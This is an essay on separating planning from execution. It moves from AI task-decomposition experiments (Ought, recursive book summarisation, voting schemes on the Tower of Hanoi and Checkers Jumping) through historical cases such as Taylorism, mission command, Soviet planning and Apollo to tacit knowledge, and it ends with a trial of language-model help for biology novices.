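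Ought expected larger trees and clearer rebuttals to help, but it never published a test of either. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the group ended these experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that first supported forecasting. Wei Dai, commenting under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, later wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened. His description is fair, because the experiments show that splitting is slow and error-prone when people with little practice do it, but not how much better a practised group could get.

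### Giving the pieces to language models

Language models made these experiments easier to run, because a researcher can call a model thousands of times without recruiting anyone. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried splitting arithmetic problems into steps for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On the simplest nested expressions, the model got 15% right when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out each step. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 1.6% and 17%. Splitting helped a lot, but one wrong step usually made the final answer wrong.

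On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored about the same as guessing, with or without worked solutions to imitate. Splitting a problem is useful only if the pieces are easier than the whole, and EleutherAI suspected that the worked steps still contained large unstated leaps, such as realising that a problem calls for the formula distance = speed × time.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had versions of GPT-3 summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Its input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit. During training, people rated each summary against the text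 the model had been given, so they didn't have to read the novel. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

They then had the models summarize 40 popular books from 2020, and people who had read the books rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and another 15% or so scored five, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. When someone in a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* asked for a character's hand for a dance, the model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage.

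More context would fix that error. Wu and colleagues described a harder case, in which a novel shows a growing resentment through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. If all the lowest-level summaries omit these details, the higher-level summaries can't recover them. The blender project could miss a faint smell of hot plastic in the same way, if every test report left it out as too trivial to mention.

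In September 2022 Ought released a tool for writing and debugging programs that split a task among many calls to a language model. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can use the tool to improve by hand the way a program splits its task. For instance, to find out what placebo a medical trial used, the first version of a program might look for the most relevant section of the paper and then ask the model for the answer. The developer runs it on papers with known answers and inspects the failures. If the program confuses two experiments in the same paper, the developer adds a step that lists the experiments and asks about each one separately.

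They tried this on three tasks and measured accuracy on papers that they had set aside:

| Task | Simpler program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains. People could also read every step of the programs, which mattered to Ought because it wanted people to supervise how an AI system reasons. But the developers designed the splits and could check them against correct answers, which the blender company would not have for its launch plan.

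### A million steps without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free for temporary use. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In tests published in 2025, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell sharply with more.

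Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Their system works as follows:

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The model sees the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position.
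2. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format. In their tests, responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong far more often than shorter ones.
3. The system keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. In the full run $k$ was 3.

Suppose that each response is right with probability $p$ and that only one wrong answer competes with it. The vote then picks the right move with probability

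$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If $p$ is 0.999, a single unchecked sequence of a million moves is practically certain to fail. With $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would not need much more computation per step.

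This shows the benefit of checking every handoff on a very large scale. The benefit depends on errors being independent, which they nearly were here, although one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, but say they were testing whether a system of language models can stay reliable over a very long task. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) also used the Tower of Hanoi for a similar purpose, so some of the recent evidence comes from one unusually regular puzzle.

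Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the method does much worse on a far shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two equal groups of pieces swap places along a line of squares by sliding and jumping. With 11 pieces a side, the solution takes 143 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, working one move at a time, solved it in 14% of runs, and voting raised this to 76%. With 12 pieces a side, it solved the puzzle in 16% of runs even with voting.

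The cause was a handful of hard moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. In the formula above, if $p$ is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. On such moves, more voting makes the mistake more likely. Because each call is given only the current position, later calls can't detect the mistake.

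Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model slightly larger parts of the problem at difficult points. The system asks for the next move several times and accepts it if the answers agree. If they disagree, it asks for eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote across them. Looking ahead sometimes exposes a bad move by showing that it leads to a contradiction. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs, up from none with isolated moves.

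The smallest piece is not always the best. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, sometimes did better when it could make as many moves as it liked before starting fresh. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, so asking a second model may catch errors that more votes from the first would miss. This gives some support to Drexler's call for diverse critics.

### Finding the split, and acting on the pieces

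In both puzzle experiments, people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and they tested execution. A fixed program cut up the novels, and developers designed the splits that Reppert and colleagues tested. People also made the splits in Ought's Mosaic experiments, which is one reason those experiments were so slow.

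Some researchers have tried to get models to find the split themselves. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to break estimation questions into parts, and its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A similar system, which also searched Google, answered about 30% of a set of multi-part factual questions. More recently, Meyerson and colleagues had some model calls propose ways to divide a long multiplication into two simpler problems and others vote on the proposals. They describe the early results as promising. But there are well-known ways to divide a multiplication, which is mostly not true of a product launch. Ngo doubted that people could specify the right parts in advance, and much of his objection still stands, because the best results come from tasks where they could.

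Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their approach might solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies". They also expect it to be safer, because each call has a narrow view and people can easily restrict and audit it. But a person or model with such a narrow view also can't object to the purpose of the whole project.

A bigger gap is that nearly all of these tasks consist of questions, text, code or moves on an imaginary board. The album review stays the same however long the judges take. The position of 20 disks fits in a line of text, so each call can start with everything it needs. But nobody could write down the complete state of the blender project, and the next worker might need exactly the detail that the last one left out.

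Voting also requires repeating the same task many times at low cost. The company could ask for 20 drafts of a risk assessment and compare them in an afternoon, so these methods may well help with the planner's desk work. But it can't afford to cut 20 sets of moulds at €80,000 each to find the most common result.

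## Planning staffs and operators in factories, armies and states

Factories, armies and governments have separated planning from execution for more than a century, on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. Their projects had to cope with broken machines, bad weather and sometimes an enemy. None was a controlled trial, so it is often hard to tell how much the separation contributed to a success or failure.

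### Taylor's planning room

In 1878 Frederick Winslow Taylor, later the best-known advocate of "scientific management", took a job in the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company. The machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could. When Taylor became a gang boss, he tried to raise output and spent about three years fighting men who broke their machines and blamed him for making them run the machines too hard.

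Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, put much of the trouble down to managers' ignorance of what a proper day's work was. He thought the workers under him had ten times as much knowledge and skill as he did. His remedy was for managers to collect that knowledge, turn it into rules and take over the planning:

1. Planners watch good workers, time their movements with a stopwatch and calculate how long each job should take.
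2. At least a day ahead, the planning department writes each worker an instruction card that gives the task, the method and the time allowed.
3. A worker who finishes correctly within that time earns 30% to 100% on top of ordinary wages.
4. Workers write down what they did each day, and the planners use these returns to prepare the next day's cards.

Taylor (1903) had already insisted that all orders be in writing. His *Shop Management* describes how managers at Bethlehem Steel used a single planning room to run a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long. He compared such a room to the drafting office where engineers draw a machine before anyone builds it.

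In Taylor's most famous example, about 75 men at Bethlehem each loaded an average of 12½ long tons of iron bars, called pigs, onto railway wagons a day. Taylor claimed that a suitable man could load 47½ tons if he was free of the load for 57% of the day. That is about 1,160 pigs of 92 pounds each, or one every half-minute in a ten-hour day. He wrote that the first man he chose, whom he called Schmidt, kept up this pace for three years while his pay rose from $1.15 a day to $1.85. On these figures, the labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4.

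Schmidt worked under close supervision rather than from an instruction card. A man with a watch stood over him and told him when to lift and when to rest. Taylor also said that only about one man in eight in the gang was strong enough for the pace, so the plan worked only with hand-picked workers.

Taylor's story about Schmidt may not be true. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, checked the primary sources and concluded that the story was wrong. Daniel Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, calls it "largely apocryphal".

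Nelson's account of what Taylor's associates did elsewhere is better evidence. Between 1901 and 1915 they introduced his methods in nearly 200 American businesses, mostly factories. They spent most of their time on machines, materials, schedules and records. They did no time and motion studies in a third of the factories, and at least half of the workers carried on much as before. Improvements in output and cost came overwhelmingly from fewer delays, better communication and wage incentives. Few firms tried to replace skilled workers' expertise with instructions.

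The planning room was good at getting the right materials to the right machine on the right day. An AI planner copies this successful part of Taylor's system when it schedules the delivery of the blender's moulds, but telling the toolmaker how to hold the cutter copies a part that the factories mostly left out.

Taylor's system also needed honest information from people who might be worse off for giving it. Nelson found that many workers suspected time studies were a pretext for cutting their pay, and that in many cases they were right.

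### Orders that give the purpose

The Prussian army gave its planning to a permanent body of specially trained officers, the general staff. Under Helmuth von Moltke, who led it from 1857 to 1888, these officers alternated between staff work and service with the troops, so they had both written and received plans. In 1870 the staff's railway timetables brought about 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days. Station masters were expected to follow the timetables exactly, because a change could put two trains on the same stretch of track at once.

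Moltke didn't think anyone could plan a battle this way. He wrote that no plan of operations is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and he advised commanders to order only what their subordinates could not decide for themselves. In this approach, which became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, an order states the task and its purpose and leaves the method to the officer who carries it out. The officer reports what he has done and found, and his superior uses the report to set the next task.

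In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, US Army lieutenant colonel Lawrence Shattuck describes mission command in the German army as a social norm more than a set of procedures. It depended on superiors knowing their subordinates well enough to trust their judgment, and on subordinates trusting their superiors to support whatever they did in good faith. Shattuck thought the US Army had copied the written statement of "commander's intent" and left out most of the rest.

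Leaving the method open has drawbacks too. In August 1870 one of Moltke's army commanders, Karl von Steinmetz, marched across another army's path and later attacked over a ravine at Gravelotte with heavy losses. Shattuck gives the example of the 1956 Israeli campaign in Sinai, where General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target and a direction and told them not to ask for more men. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of a strong controlling hand.

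The British plan for 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, prescribed much more. The artillery would shell the German positions for a week, then move its fire from one line to the next at fixed times while the infantry advanced behind it. The planners assumed that the bombardment would destroy the defences and that the infantry could keep to the timetable.

Neither assumption held along most of the front. According to Britain's National Army Museum, perhaps 30% of the shells failed to explode, and most of the 14 attacking divisions could not keep up with the barrage. German soldiers had time to climb out of their dugouts and man their machine guns. The British suffered more than 57,000 casualties that day, including over 19,000 dead.

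Very little reliable information reached the people who could have changed the plan. Shellfire cut telephone lines, and many runners died carrying messages. Near Beaumont-Hamel, commanders mistook a white flare for a signal that the first troops had succeeded and sent more. About 800 men of the Newfoundland Regiment went forward, and some 700 were killed, wounded or missing.

The Lonsdale Battalion's *Record of the XIth (Service) Battalion (Lonsdale)* reproduces a battalion commander's last notes to his companies, which include the line "All not hit must push on." He also wrote that he would stay in his proper place if all went well. Things did not go well, and he was killed after going forward.

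All this had causes besides the detail of the plan. The Western Front Association's *The True Texture of the Somme* puts more weight on the quality of the German army and the British shortage of experienced officers and sergeants. French troops, who did well that day, also prepared in detail, and Fandom's wiki article *First day on the Somme* mentions an 82-page French pamphlet on methodical attack. The British divisions next to them also took most of their objectives, with the help of much stronger artillery. The timetable did the most damage where its assumptions failed, because the officers who could see this had no power to bring the barrage back.

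### How often subordinates did what their commanders meant

Shattuck tested how well commanders convey their purpose to subordinates. He studied four US Army battalions, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders had a week to write orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commanders.

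An investigator next gave each company commander two pieces of unexpected news. One was that something had blocked his company from its task, though the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. The other was that the company had finished its task easily and he had to choose what to do next. The battalion commanders had already described the response they would expect to each.

In 17 of the 32 cases (53%), the battalion commander judged that the response matched his intent. Shattuck thought this count was generous. In three of the matches, the company commander had misread the situation and made the expected choice by coincidence. In another three, the two commanders' decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted the answer because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34% of all cases.

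The company commanders who did well went back to the written orders and the statement of intent, located friendly and enemy forces, and planned to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who did badly mostly didn't refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task while a disaster next to them threatened the whole operation. Others refused to act without more information. In some instances the two officers disagreed about a technical term. If they mean different things by "delay", for example, a clear order can still produce the wrong action.

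With only 32 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%, even if the cases were independent. A mismatch is also not necessarily a mistake, because the company commander may have had the better idea. Still, these officers had shared training, a common vocabulary and two weeks to prepare, which is more than the blender company's managers and toolmaker are likely to have.

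Shattuck's data don't clearly support the common view, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, that the trust and understanding behind mission command take time to build. His company commanders had worked for their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and longer relationships didn't seem to produce more matches. With only 16 commanders, though, he could have missed a real effect.

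Longer written explanations may not help. The researcher Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck reprints one that mostly tells each unit what to do. When a subordinate asked the writer to clarify the subordinate's mission, the writer named the one job that had to succeed and said that a neighbouring force would not get through if it failed. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent. From the Green Notebook's *Commanders As Communicators* (2017) urges officers to explain their intent aloud, because subordinates find the spoken version easier to remember and pass on.

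### Soviet planning

From 1928 the Soviet government tried to run most of the economy by plan. Gosplan, the state planning committee, relied on *material balances*. For each important product, such as steel, it compared the expected supply from production, imports and stocks with the total amount users would need. If the two didn't match, Gosplan raised a production target or cut a user's allocation. Ministries passed the targets down to factories, and the factories sent back output figures and requests for materials.

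Every change affected other balances. Extra steel required extra coal, and the mines then needed more machinery, which required steel. *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, quotes the economist Arthur Lewis's argument that planners who have made thousands of calculations to fit a plan together will resist any revision, because they can't alter one part without altering the whole. In practice the Soviet authorities changed targets often, but they usually patched the worst shortage and left the other figures inconsistent.

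Factory directors' reports to planners were also unreliable. A director who greatly exceeded his target could expect a higher one the next year, so he had reason to understate what his factory could make and overstate the materials it needed. Targets also distorted what factories made. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them by the tonne.

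Soviet managers kept production going by breaking the rules. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who studied interviews with former managers, described how they hoarded materials, traded favours and employed *tolkachi*, or "pushers". A factory that had run out of bearings would send its pusher to the supplier with gifts and a persuasive story. The official plan specified who should receive the bearings, but it often took the pusher to get them delivered. The people carrying out the plan were doing some of the coordination that the planners had left undone.

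Soviet planning achieved some of what its leaders wanted. Steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. The government also seized grain from the peasants to support its industrial programme, and millions died in the famine of 1932–33. In 1941 it moved some 1,500 large factories east, out of the German army's reach, and within two years the country was making more tanks than Germany. Central planning worked best when the government had a few priorities and would sacrifice almost anything else for them. It did much worse at supplying ordinary goods, such as shoes in the right sizes. By Western estimates, economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s.

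The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known general argument against such planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much economically useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle on Thursdays or a lorry about to return half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it is too particular and changes too quickly to go into the statistics a planner receives. Hayek thought prices let people coordinate without collecting this knowledge in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

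Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who defended socialist planning, wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations of an economy in less than a second. This answers the complaint that planning requires too much calculation, but not Hayek's objection that nobody could gather the right numbers.

An AI planner weakens his argument somewhat, because it could read machine logs, delivery records and every message from the factory floor, including details that no statistician would have bothered to collect. But Soviet factory directors often had good reason to lie about capacity they knew perfectly well. That problem is separate from the difficulty of sending knowledge, and more computing power does not make directors honest.

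### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and two American astronauts landed on 20 July 1969. At its peak the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, most of them outside NASA, the US space agency. Boeing built the rocket's first stage, North American Aviation the second stage and the command module, Douglas the third stage and Grumman the lunar module.

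Engineers from the organisations on each side of a boundary agreed an *interface control document* so that these pieces would fit together. It could give the position of every bolt, the voltage on each pin of a connector, or the loads that one part would place on another. Neither organisation could then change its side without the other's agreement. These documents served the same purpose as a chip foundry's design rules.

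Unlike a foundry's rules, the Apollo interfaces were for machines nobody had built before, and they kept changing. After a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in January 1967, George Low took over management of the spacecraft and set up a board to control every change. In the two years before the landing, the board met 90 times, considered nearly 1,700 changes and approved more than 1,300. NASA's senior engineers, flight controllers and astronauts sat on the board with the contractors' managers, so they could find out in one meeting how a change to one part would affect the rest. NASA also kept its own staff at the contractors' factories.

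The interfaces still covered only what their writers expected to matter. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew took refuge in the lunar module, where they needed more cartridges to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The command module had spares, but those were square and the lunar module took round ones. Nobody had planned for one spacecraft to use the other's cartridges.

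Engineers in Houston built an adapter from things they knew the crew had on board, including plastic bags, a hose and tape. They tested it, then read the steps over the radio while the astronauts built their own. These were close to the best conditions for reaching a goal through instructions. The engineers had a full inventory and duplicate equipment for testing, and the astronauts had years of training, every reason to cooperate and a way to ask questions.

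### Mintzberg's case against separation

In *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg (1994) criticizes strategic planning in companies, which became fashionable in the mid-1960s. He defines planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that breaks a process into steps and produces an integrated set of decisions, and argues that this procedure rests on three false assumptions.

One mistaken assumption is that planners can predict what will happen. They may be able to forecast seasonal sales, but new technologies and sudden price rises are nearly impossible to foresee, and conditions can change while people carry out a plan. Another is that strategists can stay away from operations and work from "hard data". Such data often arrive late, leave out what people didn't count and average away the details that matter. Mintzberg says effective managers rely heavily on gossip, hearsay and what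 they see for themselves.

Mintzberg considers the remaining assumption, that a formal procedure can produce a strategy, the most important. He argues that planning breaks things down, whereas inventing a strategy requires combining them in a new way. People also learn what they want to do by acting. For example, a salesperson tries a different kind of customer, colleagues copy her, and the company ends up in a new market that nobody had chosen. Mintzberg also argues that a strategy people couldn't implement was a bad one, even when executives blame the workers for its failure.

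One of his examples is the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where a British plan didn't allow for steady rain and a quarter of a million soldiers became casualties. He repeats a claim that no senior officer looked at the battlefield in four months. Historians dispute stories of this kind, but his argument doesn't depend on the claim being strictly true.

Apollo's managers started from a goal, divided the work among thousands of organisations, wrote down how the parts would fit together and finished on time. Mintzberg's argument can accommodate this success, since he accepts detailed planning once a strategy exists. He calls this *strategic programming* and recommends it for organisations, such as airlines, that are confident their environment is fairly stable and need to coordinate many operations tightly.

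Apollo met the second condition. It partly met the first, because the Moon's orbit is predictable and the goal stayed the same for eight years. But its technology was far less settled than an airline's, so his rule seems too restrictive. Detailed planning can work with unfamiliar technology if engineers keep testing the parts and revising the documents.

Apollo mostly supports his view on the separation of thinking from doing. Many of NASA's planners initially wanted to land one large spacecraft on the Moon or assemble the mission in orbit around the Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre, argued for a small lander that would rejoin the main ship in lunar orbit, bypassing several managers to do so. NASA adopted the idea in 1962. In August 1968, when the lunar module was running late, Low proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without it, and Apollo 8 flew there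 that December. In both cases, people close to the technical work changed the strategy.

Research on ordinary organisations doesn't settle whether strategic planning improves performance. George, Walker and Monster, in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 31 studies and found a moderate positive relationship, which was especially strong when performance was measured by whether organisations achieved their goals. This counts against Mintzberg's harsher remarks about planning, although organisations that are doing well may have more time to plan. *Over Half A Century Of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes findings in this field as mixed and inconsistent.

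### When the division worked, and what an AI planner would change

The successful planners knew the work well. Moltke's officers had served with troops, and NASA's engineers could follow their contractors' designs. An AI planner may know more engineering than any of them, but it will never have worked in the factory. The company will have to make up for this by letting it question the people there and see the raw records.

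They also had some way of dealing with surprises. They could fix the method in advance when they controlled the conditions, as with the Prussian railways. Otherwise they had to let the people carrying out the plan adapt, or revise the plan quickly enough to be useful. An AI planner would help most with surprises. It could recalculate a whole plan in minutes, whereas Gosplan's staff patched only the worst shortage, and it could tell everyone affected by a change. It could also explain the purpose of an instruction to a toolmaker in his own terms and answer his questions at any hour, so using it would be more like talking to the engineers in Houston than following a written order.

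Faster planning is of little use if information arrives late. On the Somme, even a perfect new timetable would have had to travel along the same broken telephone lines. The blender company has better communications, but if the laboratory takes three weeks to run its tests, the planner must wait that long for the results. Somebody must also have the authority to impose a change. Low's board could make two contractors accept a redesign, but an AI planner can only recommend one unless the managers back it.

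The executors also need good reasons to carry out the plan and report honestly. Taylor paid bonuses, the Prussians relied on trust, and the Apollo crews' lives depended on accurate information. Soviet directors, however, benefited from misleading the planners. The blender company could easily have the same problem. If the sales manager's bonus depends on beating her forecast, she will probably give the planner a low one, and the factory will then make too few blenders even if the planner's calculations are correct.

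## What written instructions leave out

Soviet factory directors kept things from the planners on purpose, but people also leave things out of documents when they are trying to be helpful. One reason is *tacit knowledge*, which is knowledge that people use in their work but haven't written down or can't. The chemist Michael Polanyi popularized the idea in the 1950s. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because most people who can do it couldn't explain how they keep their balance.

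The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five kinds of tacit knowledge that scientists pass on when they visit each other's laboratories. For someone writing a plan, they come down to three problems:

- Nobody bothered to write it down, or somebody chose not to. Everyone at the blender factory may know that the second moulding machine needs an hour to warm up, but no document mentions it.
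- The writer doesn't know that the reader lacks it. Two people can pay attention to different details of the same job, so one never mentions what the other never thinks to ask. The writer may also do something important out of habit without realising that it matters.
- People learn it only by being shown or by doing it. A toolmaker knows from the feel of a cutter that it is going blunt, and a paragraph about the feeling won't teach it to an apprentice.

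A longer document can solve only the first of these problems. Much of the local knowledge Hayek wrote about is also part of that first problem, since the people who have it could often pass it on if asked.

### Copying a laser from published papers

In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days. But Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one.

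Some of the omissions were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

In other cases the diagram didn't show what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described builders who worked from a laser's circuit diagram and naturally put its large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

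Written instructions could also be too demanding. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one British group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

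A few laboratories were working on a new device that even its inventors didn't fully understand. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Later articles were much more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, but one American group still telephoned an article's writers to check the figures before trying to follow it.

Collins later studied a measurement that took much longer to copy. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that a sapphire crystal rings for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, with a quality factor of up to 400 million (a higher number means longer ringing). Nobody in the West got above about 50 million until June 1999, when a Glasgow group passed 100 million after exchanging visits with the Russians.

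The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and the thread must absorb almost none of its vibration. The Russians had written in a book that a film of fat on the thread was important, but not how much to use. The Russian who visited Glasgow greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that this worked only with some people's skin. The book also had a drawing with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. Above all, the group learned patience from the Russian, who kept making tiny changes for days, while they had been accepting a reading after a morning of similar results.

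Collins recommended that scientific papers report how many attempts the first success took and how many a practised person still needs. An AI planner could include such figures in its plans if the people carrying out the plans reported them. A toolmaker who knows that a jug of a certain shape usually takes eight trial mouldings is less likely to give up on a good design after three.

### Photocopier technicians and their manuals

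By 1984, Julian Orr of Xerox's research centre in California was studying the company's repair technicians. Their manuals led them through a series of tests to a repair, which worked for familiar faults. A book chapter from Books In Progress describes how the technicians solved the most baffling faults by talking, and learned a great deal from the "war stories" they told each other about difficult machines. In one of Orr's cases, a copier's error code pointed to the wrong part, and a technician and a specialist found the real fault by comparing the copier with others they remembered.

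Orr (1996), in *Talking About Machines*, portrayed copier repair as skilled improvisation that involves the customer as well as the machine. A review, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), quotes his view that technicians look after a triangular relationship between themselves, their customers and the copiers. A customer who can describe a noise accurately may save the technician an hour. The official job description left out much of this.

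Xerox later built a database called Eureka, where technicians could publish tips after colleagues had checked them. So technicians could write down quite a lot of what they knew once the company asked for it. The database helped less with faults nobody had solved yet.

Another anthropologist at the centre, Lucy Suchman, filmed people trying to use a large copier with a computerised help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she described how the system inferred what users were doing from the few things it could detect, such as a button press or a closed cover. If someone misunderstood an instruction but happened to press a button that fitted the system's plan, the system moved on to the next step and the user got more confused.

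Suchman thought of plans as something people use while deciding what to do. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route from the bank, but once in the water she has to respond to the current. The plan helps her get into a good position to use her skill.

In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Philip Agre (1988) used this idea to argue against the usual view in AI research, which treated a plan as a kind of computer program that controls a person's actions. He called a plan "merely one resource among many" and said that plans never directly specify what people do. That is too strong as a general rule, since Prussian station masters followed their timetables to the minute, but Agre was writing about everyday routines, and his view fits the toolmaker and the sales manager quite well. A document for them should give reasons as well as steps, much as mission command does, so that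 they can choose sensibly when a step doesn't fit.

### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what the rules require. This disrupts work because the rules don't describe the whole job. When British railway unions worked to rule in April 1972, they badly disrupted the trains. The Court of Appeal held that following the rules in order to disrupt the railway was a breach of the workers' contracts. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers could bring traffic to a halt by obeying every article of the traffic code.

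Most of what written instructions leave out is coordination. In a later book, Collins used cycling to make a related distinction. Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, but riding in traffic also depends on knowing what other people expect, which differs between cities. As Keith Taber explains in a review, Collins thinks a very significant part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and that individuals draw on it.

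A work-to-rule exaggerates the gap between the rules and the job, because strikers choose the slowest reading of each rule and often refuse overtime as well. But workers in any warehouse normally give the kind of help that strikers withhold. When a lorry arrives early, somebody moves a pallet of blenders out of its way and tells the next shift. The launch plan doesn't mention this, and the planner may never learn that it happened. A company that paid its staff strictly for following the plan could lose this help without understanding why deliveries had slowed.

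### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) were concerned that language models might help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they tested how much the models help people without practical experience. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

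Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without language models. Participants in both groups were given goals but no protocols, and nobody in the laboratory taught them the techniques. The people who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

The main measure was whether people succeeded at all three tasks in the core sequence. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to show which group did better. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that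 with rates this low, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The group that had the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The biggest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

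After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. Participants with language models also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were completed by a higher share of participants with language models than without.

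This is decent evidence against a very large average benefit for novices using mid-2025 models in these conditions. It doesn't show that the models were useless, and it is weak evidence about how much newer ones would help. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the study was easier than a full project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them.

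The trial is also weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it first appears. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had much more trouble with a task that required them to choose materials and work out a design, and the models often gave them wrong answers on it. A model that was more accurate about biology could correct such errors without anyone gaining manual skill.

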